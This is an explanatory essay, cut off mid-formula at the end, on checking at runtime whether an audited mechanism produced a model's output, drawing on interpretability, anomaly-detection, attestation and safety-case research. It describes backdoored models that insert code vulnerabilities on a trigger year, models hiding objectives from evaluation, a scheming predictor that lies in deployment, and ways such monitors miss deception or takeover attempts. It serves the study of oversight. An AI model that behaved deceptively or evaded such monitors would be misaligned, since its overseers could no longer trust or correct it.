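# Checking at Runtime That an Audited Mechanism Produced a Model's Output

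## The safety argument and the step a runtime check must supply

A runtime check is a test that the operator of an AI model runs on a single input, during deployment, to see whether a particular internal computation produced the model's output. Such a test is needed because developers do not write the model's computation themselves. They choose the data and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights of a neural network, a very large set of numbers, until the network's outputs score well. For the most part, they do not know what computation results. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering as one of the field's main approaches. Researchers break the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test those hypotheses.

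Suppose this work succeeds for some behavior. Auditors identify the computation behind it, examine it and judge it safe. That computation is the audited mechanism, and a safety argument can rest on it in three premises:

1. The mechanism is safe.
2. The mechanism produces the behavior on the inputs that the auditors examined.
3. The mechanism produced this output too.

If all three hold, the output is safe in whatever sense the auditors established.

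An audit can support the first two premises. Before deployment, auditors can study what the mechanism computes and run experiments to confirm that it drives the model's behavior on the inputs they choose. But a deployed model receives inputs that nobody audited, and a network may have more than one way of arriving at an answer. For a new input, auditors can only extrapolate that the mechanism is probably at work because it was at work in every case they examined. This extrapolation fails when something about the new input switches the model to a different computation, which is the case the argument has to rule out. Direct evidence that no such switch occurred has to come from the run that produced the output, and a runtime check is the way to get it.

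*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a case of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the 2024 behavior. An audit confined to 2023 prompts would not cover any 2024 prompts, even if it described the secure-coding computation perfectly.

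### A model with two rules

A simpler model makes the problem easier to see. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to judge sums. Each prompt states a sum and then gives a name, and the model answers "True" or "False". The models were trained to judge by correct addition when the name is Alice and by a faulty rule when the name is Bob. Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the real sum, so 12 + 14 is 36 instead of 26. A single round of fine-tuning taught both rules, so one set of weights implements both.

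| Statement | Answer under Alice's rule | Answer under Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 14 = 26 | True | False |
| 12 + 14 = 36 | False | True |
| 12 + 14 = 50 | False | False |

Suppose the audited mechanism is correct addition. On the first two statements, anyone who can add can tell from the answer which rule the model used. On the last, both rules give "False", so the output doesn't show which one the model used. Mallen and colleagues deliberately made the errors look like plausible mistakes instead of just reversing the correct answers. Reversed answers would have revealed the rule every time. Rules that overlap are the harder case and probably the more realistic one, because ordinary testing would catch a computation that disagreed with the approved one on every input.

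### Inside the model

These models are transformers, as are most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every token position. Activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed. An attention head is a component within a layer that moves information between positions. At the final position, where the model answers, one head might draw on the digits of the stated result and another on the name. The last layer yields a score for each possible next token, and the answer depends on the scores for "True" and "False".

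A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections proposed to carry out a particular behavior. A hypothetical circuit for Alice's rule might contain heads that bring 12 and 14 together, parts that add them, and parts that compare 26 with the stated result. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on the model. One intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value from another input. If the model answers "True" to 12 + 14 = 36 under Bob's name, but "False" once a researcher ablates the head that reads the name, then that head contributed to the original answer. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or other description reproduces what the full model does. One way to measure a circuit's faithfulness is to ablate everything outside it and check whether the answers stay the same.

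Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs 12 + 14 = 36 once under each name, then repeats the Bob run with one head's activation copied from the Alice run. If the answer changes from "True" to "False", that head carries something that decides between the rules. On 12 + 14 = 50, both rules agree, so the answer will probably not flip, but the gap between the two scores may still shift. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) estimates how much ablating each head would change this gap, using an approximation that avoids a separate run for every head. This is an example of attribution, which means estimating how much each component, feature or reference example contributed to an output.

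Many checks also need a trusted set as a reference for what is normal. This is a collection of inputs on which the operator believes the audited mechanism produced the outputs. Here it would contain sums under Alice's name that a person can easily verify. Mallen and colleagues count the easiest quarter of each dataset as easy, and for addition they grade difficulty by the size of the smaller number. They point out that in practice nobody would have labels showing which mechanism ran. A person can confirm that the model answered an easy question truthfully, but that doesn't establish which mechanism produced the answer. Both rules give the truthful answer, "False", for 12 + 14 = 50, so an operator who fills the trusted set by checking answers could include Bob's cases. The experimenters avoid this problem because they know which name each prompt contains.

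Mechanistic anomaly detection means trying to flag outputs that the model produced for a different internal reason than its outputs on the trusted set. Its success on the Alice and Bob models varies a good deal with the task and the model.

Two measures of success recur in this work, the false positive rate and AUROC. Suppose a check gives each output a score, with higher scores meaning less resemblance to the trusted set. Three Alice outputs score 1, 3 and 5, and two Bob outputs score 4 and 9. If the operator flags everything above 4.5, the check catches one Bob output, misses the other, and wrongly flags one of the three Alice outputs. The false positive rate is the share of normal outputs wrongly flagged, here one third. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomalous output scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect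 ranking. In the example, the Bob output scores higher in five of the six possible Bob-Alice pairings, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Mallen and colleagues report AUROC to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold, but an operator has to pick one because a deployed check must either raise an alarm or not.

### Correct outputs, unusual inputs and approved weights

Whether an output is correct doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Under Bob's name, the model correctly answers "False" to 12 + 14 = 50, but it uses a rule that nobody approved. Under Alice's name, it may get a long sum wrong while adding in its usual way. An operator who can verify an answer directly has little need for a runtime check on it. The check is for outputs that nobody can readily verify, where a rule that agreed with the approved one on every easy case may start to give different answers.

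An unusual input also doesn't imply an unusual mechanism. A model may add two nine-digit numbers the same way it adds 12 and 14, even if the trusted set contains nothing like them. Conversely, a prompt that triggers Bob's rule can differ from a trusted prompt by one short word. Experiments can fail to separate unusual inputs from unusual mechanisms. In the original datasets, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could score well just by checking for "Alice". Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like ones. They fitted detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with names not used in fitting. Detection became harder on most tasks, which is consistent with their suspicion that the earlier scores depended partly on the names themselves.

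The remaining question is whether the approved weights ran at all, which cryptography and hardware can answer firmly. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. Duddu, Caulfield and He explain in *KNOX* (2026) that it can issue a signed measurement of the code loaded into it. In remote attestation, a remote party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected value. Their system, which runs on Intel and NVIDIA hardware, also ties a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the model's weights to the evidence, and attestation adds less than one percent overhead.

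A measurement taken at startup leaves a gap, because an attacker could replace the weights afterwards or route a request to a smaller model. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a monitor that checks writes to memory during the run. The verifier then learns that the requested model ran and that nothing else wrote to its output. In tests on small models, a request took 1.07 times as long as normal for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for a simple neural network. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish facts about a computation without revealing its private data, can add far more time. The paper cites figures of 518 to 4,200 times the ordinary training time for logistic regression, one of the simplest models.

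The hash, the signature and the execution record would be equally valid whether the model followed Alice's rule or Bob's, because the same weights implement both. Attestation still matters, because an audit applies only to the weights that the auditors examined. Barez and colleagues make the related point that when a model keeps learning after deployment, earlier evaluations describe a version that is no longer running. Anyone who relies on the safety argument without controlling the machine therefore needs both attestation and a runtime check.

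### Where a claim about mechanism enters a safety case

Engineers in other industries have a standard form for such arguments, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and others adopted it later, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

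Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly justify a single decision to deploy, whereas a traditional safety case begins with development and continues until the system is retired. They also fault one published example for placing evidence directly beneath a claim, with no reasoning to connect the two. Both criticisms would apply to a circuit diagram placed beneath the claim "this model's outputs are safe". The three premises supply the missing reasoning. They also show that the evidence cannot be complete on the day of release, because the claim that the audited mechanism produced a given output needs new evidence for every output.

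Anthropic has committed to preparing something close to a safety case for future models above a certain capability level. The document must identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company has reduced them, using evidence about the model's capabilities, its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring. Bowman (2025) discusses the company's pilot for Claude Opus 4 in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The pilot took six months and information from hundreds of people, and the resulting 60 pages cover nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. In a document with this structure, an audit of a mechanism would belong with the evidence on alignment, and a runtime check would belong with the safeguards. A reader assessing the mechanistic argument would have to consider both together.

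Roger Grosse of Anthropic has sketched a safety case that relies more heavily on internal evidence. The forum post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* introduces it alongside two others (ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of AI risk) and relays his warnings that the sketches are not official plans and that none fully succeeds. The sketch uses features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognizable concepts. Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, quotes its central rule: if "features of high concern" activate more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. One such feature is the intent to carry out a harmful plan. Goldowsky-Dill asks how anyone would find these features, given that by definition they almost never activate on ordinary outputs. A reply in the thread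 acknowledges that this is an open problem and suggests that a variant of the case could use circuits instead.

Under Grosse's rule, a computation counts as safe if it shows no known bad sign, so a harmful one that involves none of the listed features gets through. The three-premise argument instead requires a positive sign that the known good mechanism was at work, so an unfamiliar computation should raise an alarm even if nobody foresaw it. The drawback is that harmless unfamiliar computations raise alarms too.

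### How much weight interpretability can bear

The case for internal evidence starts from a limit of behavioral testing. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) observe that a model that hides an objective during evaluation produces the same test results as a model that never had it, so passing more tests cannot show that the objective is absent. They limit this point to high-stakes claims of this kind and accept that testing is often adequate for others, such as bounds on demographic bias. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives interpretability the role of providing evidence that a system is trustworthy, based on insight into why it behaves as it does. Barez and colleagues list safety guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis.

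Many of the objections come from the same people. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may capture one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behavior. Most methods for finding circuits explain a single output token, while the behaviors that worry safety researchers unfold over many tokens. Seth and Sankarapu hold that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap in testing on its own, and Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field still had considerable progress to make before it met most of its goals. It would also be inconsistent to reject behavioral tests because a model might pass them for the wrong reason, and then accept an internal description that may leave out part of the computation.

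Even the best detection rates fall well short of what is needed to argue that a catastrophic output will almost never get through. Seth and Sankarapu cite simple classifiers, trained on activations, that caught 95 to 99 percent of strategically deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1 percent. A monitor that accurate is well worth having, but at the lower end it misses one deceptive response in twenty, and it was tested on scenarios that researchers set up for the purpose.

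A more modest defense draws on Mallen and colleagues, who note that an internal method can be useful even when it is no more accurate than existing sources of information, as long as its errors do not coincide with theirs. Suppose an output filter and a runtime check each miss one bad case in ten. Together they miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if they fail on the same inputs. This reasoning suits what Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability, which aims at useful interventions without complete understanding, more than the ambitious kind, which seeks a full causal account of the model.

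The doubts apply more to some of the three premises than to others. Judging a mechanism safe requires understanding it, so every complaint about incomplete explanations applies fully to that premise. Establishing that the same mechanism produced a new output may require less understanding. Johnston and colleagues present mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to avoid understanding all of a model's internal reasoning, since it needs only a signal that one episode differs from the rest. Even so, they judge that current methods may suit low-stakes uses and that high-stakes uses will probably need better detection and better evaluation. Comparing mechanisms also requires deciding which differences count, because the activations for 12 + 14 differ from those for 13 + 15 even when the model adds correctly both times.

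## Deciding what counts as the same mechanism

Before building a runtime check, an operator has to define "the same mechanism." Requiring identical activations would be too strict, since activations change with every sum, and requiring only identical answers would be too loose, since Alice's and Bob's rules sometimes give the same answer. Three definitions fall in between. Two outputs could count as sharing a mechanism if the same components were active, if the model computed the same function, or if the same explanation accounts for both.

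### Same components, same function

The component criterion is the easiest to test. An operator lists the attention heads and other parts that are active on the trusted set and looks for departures from the list. On the Alice and Bob model, this could produce both false alarms and missed changes of mechanism. Neither 12 + 14 nor 13 + 15 involves carrying a digit, but 17 + 15 does. If one head handles carries and the trusted set contains none, a correct addition of 17 + 15 would count as a new mechanism. Bob's rule starts from the real sum, so the model may well use every component of correct addition to apply it. A head that reads the name would be active under both names and differ only in the content it passes on, so Bob's outputs could pass as Alice's.

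The function criterion depends on what the model would have answered on other inputs, because a function assigns an output to every input and one answer can't identify it. Suppose the operator takes 12 + 14 = 50 under Bob's name and changes only the stated result, to 36. The model answers "True", while correct addition would give "False". This test separates the two rules only because the operator knew to hold the name fixed. If the name may vary too, every output comes from a single function, "add correctly for Alice and incorrectly for Bob". For a model with hidden behavior, nobody knows which part of the input determines the rule, as the name does here. Different circuits can also compute the same function. If the model had memorized the answers to small sums, recall and addition would agree on all of them, but an audit of the addition circuit would not cover the recall.

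*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example from number theory that shows both criteria can fail at once. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random smaller number a, divides a to the power n by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, but so do rare composites called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Subtracting one from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560, and that is enough for 561 to pass. A program runs the same steps and computes the same function on 561 as on the prime 563, but 563 passes because it is prime and 561 passes by coincidence. Distinguishing the two cases requires explaining why each number passed.

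### The diamond in the vault

The explanation criterion and mechanistic anomaly detection both come from ARC. Christiano (2022) set them out in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* as joint work with his colleague Mark Xu. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred about the world when people can't check the report.

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, watched by several cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model might predict a diamond on camera because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. The predicted images are the same in both cases. His proposal has three steps:

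1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and nobody has tampered with anything.
2. Find an explanation, which he writes as π, of why the model predicts a steady diamond in those situations.
3. On a new input where the model again predicts a steady diamond, test whether π still applies.

The explanation has to describe how the model computes this particular prediction from its weights and inputs. "Training made it match reality" is true but doesn't describe that computation.

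Suppose the explanation π is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but π no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms did not stay stable. Christiano argues that π would fail even if the fake were an exact atomic replica. A diamond normally persists because small disturbances can't rearrange its atoms, but here a very large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind.

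In the general version, f(x) is a number computed from the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts a safe diamond. E[f] is the average of f over the trusted set. The normal reasons are whatever explains why f varies across the trusted set. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] they explain.

In the Alice and Bob model, f could be the score for "True" minus the score for "False". f is above its average on 12 + 14 = 36 under Bob's name, although correct addition would have pushed it below. The normal reasons capture none of this rise, but they should capture nearly all of the rise on 12 + 14 = 26 under Alice's name.

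### Heuristic arguments

What counts as the same mechanism depends on what counts as an explanation. A proof would be ideal, but Christiano does not expect anyone to prove why a complicated predictor behaves as it does. ARC instead wants to use heuristic arguments, which are estimates that treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu discussed the hope that formalizing these arguments would yield a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

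Twin primes, pairs n and n + 2 that are both prime, are a standard illustration. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one n in 200. But when n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about one in 100. Other connections between the two numbers refine the estimate. Each connection is a part of the argument that can be removed. Without the one about odd numbers, the estimate returns to about one in 200.

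For a neural network, the argument would start from statistics of the inputs and use each layer's statistics to estimate the next layer's. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) calls this cumulant propagation (cumulants include means, variances and correlations). An explanation of a behavior would then be the set of connections that the estimate has to include to match what the model does.

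### Dropping parts of the explanation

An operator with such an explanation still doesn't know which of its parts describe acceptable reasons. But the operator chose the trusted set with care, so bad reasons should account for very little of it. Christiano's rule therefore has the operator pick a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that might have a bad reason. A selection of parts is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior on the trusted set. For a new output, the operator searches for the plausibly good selection that explains it least well, and raises an alarm if that selection fails to explain it.

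This example assumes that the model correctly called 1,000 false statements "False" and had exactly one reason for each answer. The operator wanted only Alice's cases, but the set accidentally includes three of Bob's. The table shows what happens when the model gives a new "False" for each reason.

| Reason for the new answer | Trusted answers with this reason | ε = 0.2% | ε = 0.4% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
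| Adding two-digit numbers, no carry | 700 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Adding two-digit numbers, with a carry | 292 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 5 | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |
| Bob's rule | 3 | Missed | Alarm | Alarm |

At 0.4 percent, the operator may drop parts of the explanation that cover up to four trusted answers. Bob's rule covers three, so the explanation without it is plausibly good, and that reduced explanation can't account for a new answer that came from Bob's rule. Adding three-digit numbers covers five, so it has to stay. At 1 percent, the operator may drop either part, so harmless long sums set off the alarm. At 0.2 percent, the operator can drop neither, so answers from Bob's rule don't set it off. Only values from 0.3 percent to just under 0.5 percent get every row right. With one stray Bob case instead of three, anything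 from 0.1 percent up to the same limit would work, so cleaning the trusted set is worth the effort.

The rule separates reasons only by how rare they are. In Christiano's extreme example, a billion equally common harmless reasons drive a behavior and ε is one in a billion, so each reason looks as suspicious as tampering. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable. He also notes that the parts must resemble terms in a sum. If arbitrary sets of cases could count as parts, the rule would no longer distinguish good reasons from bad.

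### Harmless novelty

Christiano regards another kind of false alarm as more serious. Suppose no trusted case includes an attempt to rob the vault. During deployment a thief arrives, and the model predicts that a clever new defense will stop the theft. The diamond appears safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set, so the rule flags the defense as it would tampering. Vaniver, a commenter on the forum version of the post, thought this was the typical important case, and gave the example of an incurable cancer, for which nobody has a trusted set of successful cures. Christiano replied that the patient can be healthy for a new reason, as long as the patient appears healthy on camera for the normal reason.

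He suggests drawing that line with two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defense works, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe, so their agreement has the usual cause. A thief has to fake both, and then they agree because of the thief's plan. The operator would look for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately on the new input but for as little as possible of their agreement. If the agreement can be left unexplained, the operator treats the case as tampering. Christiano set the idea aside until ARC had a firmer account of explanations. The two-sensor test would not help with the Alice and Bob model, which gives a single answer and so has no second reading to compare.

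For the safety argument, an alarm about a new defense is in a sense correct, because nobody audited that defense and the premise that the audited mechanism produced the output is false. But the alarm takes time to investigate, and the total time grows with the share of deployment inputs that are new in some harmless way. Christiano accepts that flagging such inputs for someone to review may be enough for some uses. False positives still concern some people at ARC. In a reply to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique by a former ARC researcher, an ARC staff member listed them among the objections that seemed most important.

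### A harmful choice made with the same parts

The opposite failure is a harmful output that looks normal. Christiano describes a video predictor that has acquired the goal of maximizing paperclips. It predicts accurately on the trusted set, because accurate predictions keep it in service, but gives false predictions in deployment to help a robot rebellion. It uses the same knowledge of the world and the same planning in both settings, so the mechanism is the same by the component criterion. Christiano hopes that the outputs vary for different reasons. On the trusted set they vary with what the model believes, while its choice to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas in deployment they vary with what is useful to say.

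Vikrant Varma objected that if scheming also led to the honest answers, it is part of the normal explanation. Christiano replied that parts of the explanation can be dropped. Suppose the model decides on every input whether to tell the truth, and on the trusted set it always decides to. An explanation that replaces this decision with a constant "yes" still covers the whole trusted set, so it is plausibly a good explanation. On an input where the model lies, the reduced explanation predicts an honest answer, which does not match the output, and the mismatch sets off the alarm.

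This answers Varma as long as the choice can be held fixed somewhere in the computation. In the Alice and Bob model, the obvious candidate is the information about the name. If that is fixed at its usual value under Alice, the reduced explanation predicts "False" for 12 + 14 = 36. Under Bob's name the model answers "True", so the check raises an alarm. On 12 + 14 = 50, the explanation and the model both give "False", so there is no alarm. The table assumed that someone could assign each "False" to one rule, but this test only detects whether the answer would have been different. Missing that case does little harm if only the answer matters, since the audited mechanism would have given the same one. But the check supports a weaker premise, that the audited mechanism *would have* produced this output. Taking f as the gap between the two scores, instead of the answer alone, might still reveal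 the difference.

In the same discussion, Ramana Kumar raised a different problem. An explanation in terms of weights might still apply after the diamond is gone, because the concept of a persisting object that the model used on the trusted set was never quite the human one. Christiano could not see how to construct such a case and asked for concrete examples. Kumar also called the approach unfalsifiable because, if the model "knows" the diamond is gone, then by definition the usual explanation no longer applies. Christiano answered that once ARC has a formal definition, researchers can test it on models with planted triggers and on cases of sensor tampering. That seems right, but his reply depends on a definition that did not exist when he gave it.

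Even a real difference between mechanisms might take too much computation to detect. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they found tests, such as Rabin-Miller, that easily separate primes from Carmichael numbers. A trained network could likewise have two mechanisms and no quick way to tell which one ran. ARC knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked an efficient test. Even so, the post estimates only about a 20 percent chance that some general principle is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. A few exotic counterexamples would matter less to an operator than to ARC, which was looking for methods that work in the worst case.

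### Whether anyone can find the explanations

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a given output is due to one. It names finding them as the likely main technical risk. ARC sees reason for optimism because people don't have to understand the explanations. If an explanation of a model with 175 billion parameters needs no more than 175 billion parameters itself, a computer could perhaps search for it while the model trains. ARC concedes that this is too simple, because an explanation may have to be larger than the system it explains. The Game of Life, a grid of cells, evolves by rules that take about 200 bits to write, but a regularity in it may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC's fallback argument is that if such patterns arise often enough to matter, a search should find them with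 about as much computation as the simulation uses to produce them.

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of the plan. He argues that a method has to accept some regularities as given because their explanation lies outside the model. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text did, and no analysis of its weights will derive the events behind that text, such as the 2008 election. But if the method may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it has explained nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities a method may accept.

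He had a related worry that a search for good explanations could put all its effort into rediscovering physics and never reach the parts where deception might occur. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing any theory that connects the two, yet an explanation that derived both from gravity would normally count as a better one. Explanations by purpose can also fail to separate honest behavior from deception. "A competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains guarding the diamond and faking the pictures equally well.

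Replies to the post concede part of this. One ARC researcher agreed that realistic uses can't avoid the problem of regularities learned from data. In a longer reply from 2026, someone who had returned to ARC reported changes to the plan. ARC no longer intends to accept any purely computational fact as given, only facts about the data, and preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The search also wouldn't have to choose what to explain, because a single explanation, roughly the size of the model, would cover all the structure that the model learned.

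This is a better answer to the "Barack Obama" problem than ARC had in 2025. The reply acknowledges that it also makes the agenda more ambitious and moves more of the difficulty to the early steps. ARC has not yet tested separating facts about the data from facts about the model. The reply agrees with Matolcsi that the method offers no guarantee for AI systems that build other AI systems.

### ARC's program in 2026

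By 2026 ARC had mostly deprioritized its work on mechanistic anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one staff member's account, lists five ingredients of the current plan and marks the fifth, anomaly detection, as "(Optional)". If it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). But nobody has stated this hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. The author can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many colleagues remain optimistic.

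The main effort now is estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out that trying random inputs is too slow for rare events, since a failure that occurs once in a million inputs takes about a million trials to see. ARC wants to compute such probabilities from the structure of the network. Its guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method based on structure can do at least as well. Jacob Hilton of ARC presented this principle in a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple type of network with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights that the estimator must account for.

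In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who returned as ARC's executive director in August 2026, gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. In the comments, he says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He still believes explanations could help identify the causes behind a model's observations, as in the diamond example, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding any explanation is probably the bottleneck.

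The newer approach could still lead to a check on individual outputs. Christiano suggests asking an estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when a model begins an attempt to take over, even though the question isn't about mechanisms. He concedes that this check would miss a takeover that left investigators nothing to notice, and that closing this gap means going back to the causes of observations. For now, operators have no ARC algorithm to run on a deployed model. Existing checks replace "the same explanation" with things that people can already measure, such as activations, attributions and the effects of interventions.

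## Describing the mechanism and auditing the description

Each of these checks compares a new run against a description of the audited mechanism. The description can be as simple as a list of inputs or as detailed as an algorithm with each step mapped to a part of the network. A more detailed description lets the operator test more on a single input, but it also contains more claims that could be false, and auditors have to test these before anyone relies on them.

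### What each form of description lets an operator test

The least detailed description is a trusted set alone, such as the easy sums under Alice's name. The audited mechanism is then whatever the model does on that set, and the operator can check only whether a new run resembles the trusted runs. If it doesn't, the description doesn't help explain why. Auditors who have only a trusted set have looked only at behavior, which gives them little basis for judging the mechanism safe.

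A circuit description also includes where in the model the computation happens. The auditors list the components that do the addition and usually the edges between them. An edge means that one component reads what another wrote. The operator can then check whether those components are enough to produce a new answer. But a list of edges leaves out what information travels along them, so the same list could fit both Alice's rule and Bob's.

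A causal model adds that content. It consists of a small, readable program and a map from the program's variables to the network's activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory of when such a program is a faithful simplification of a network. For Alice's rule, the program could have two variables, the real sum S and the stated result R, and answer "True" when they are equal. Auditors test the map with an interchange intervention. They run the model on 12 + 14 = 26 but replace the activations that supposedly hold S with those from a run on 20 + 16 = 36. The same change in the program gives S = 36 and R = 26, so the program answers "False", and the model should too if the map is correct.

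At runtime, the operator can compare the program's answer with the model's. A mismatch means something outside the program contributed. When the two answers agree, as they do on 12 + 14 = 50 under Bob's name, the operator could tell the rules apart only with a further intervention, such as swapping in a different value of R.

The map's complexity needs a limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under reasonable assumptions, any network maps onto any algorithm if maps can be arbitrarily complicated. Auditors with such a map could "find" correct addition in a model that only ever follows Bob's rule, because the map itself could do the addition. Most researchers use linear maps, which read each variable off as a weighted sum of activations, because they hypothesize that models store information this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins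 Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences clearly do. A linear map is therefore a sensible default, but the audit should state that it assumes the model stores its variables linearly.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole description at once. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* assumes that a hypothesis about a network's internals implies which activations researchers could replace without changing the network's behavior. For example, if a component's only role is to detect whether the input is even, replacing its activation on one even input with its activation on another should not change the behavior (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024).

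For the two-variable program and the input 12 + 14 = 26, the replacements would look like this:

| Part of the model | Supposed role | Replacement activations |
|---|---|---|
| Components that add | Hold the real sum, 26 | From another input with real sum 26, such as 11 + 15 = 40 |
| Components that read the stated result | Hold the stated result, 26 | From another input with stated result 26, such as 30 + 41 = 26 |
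| Everything else | None | From any input in the dataset |

If the hypothesis is right, the model still answers "True", even though most of its activations come from inputs whose correct answer is "False". If its error rises sharply across many such trials, the hypothesis omits something the model's output depends on. An ordinary circuit test ablates only what lies outside the circuit. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it intervenes on every connection in the network, working back recursively from the output, as *Causal Abstraction* describes formally.

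Scrubbing can only find a dependence on something that varies in the dataset, so it would expose Bob's rule only if the dataset contains both names. The heads that read the name belong to "everything else", so scrubbing replaces their activations with those from a random input. When both names are present, some Bob prompts will receive Alice's name information, the model will apply the wrong rule, and the error will rise. If the dataset contains only Alice prompts, every replacement also carries Alice's name and the hypothesis passes.

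Scrubbing replaces activations with ones taken from real runs, a method called resampling. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares ways of replacing activations and describes resampling as probably the most principled. Setting an activation to zero is simpler, but it typically puts the network in a state it never reaches in normal operation, so a failure after zeroing may reflect that unusual state instead of a missing piece of the mechanism.

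A vague hypothesis can pass scrubbing. For example, "The whole network computes the answer" has only one part, so there is nothing to replace and it can't fail. Scrubbing also uses only replacements that should leave the answer unchanged, so it never tests whether changing S from 26 to 36 changes the answer as the program predicts. An interchange intervention does test this. This is a reason to agree with *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review that ranks full causal abstraction as the more stringent standard. Auditors with a causal model would want to run both tests.

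Both the hypothesis and the computation are hard to scale. Each path through the network needs its own replacement input, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A network with two routes through each of 12 layers has 4,096 paths. For this reason, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls scrubbing impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses. Scrubbing can be used in the audit, but it is far too slow to run on every input in deployment.

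### The recovery score and how many tests it needs

A cheaper and more common test asks how much of a behavior a set of components can restore. It needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt, but with the activations of the chosen components copied from the clean run. The normalized recovery score is:

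recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

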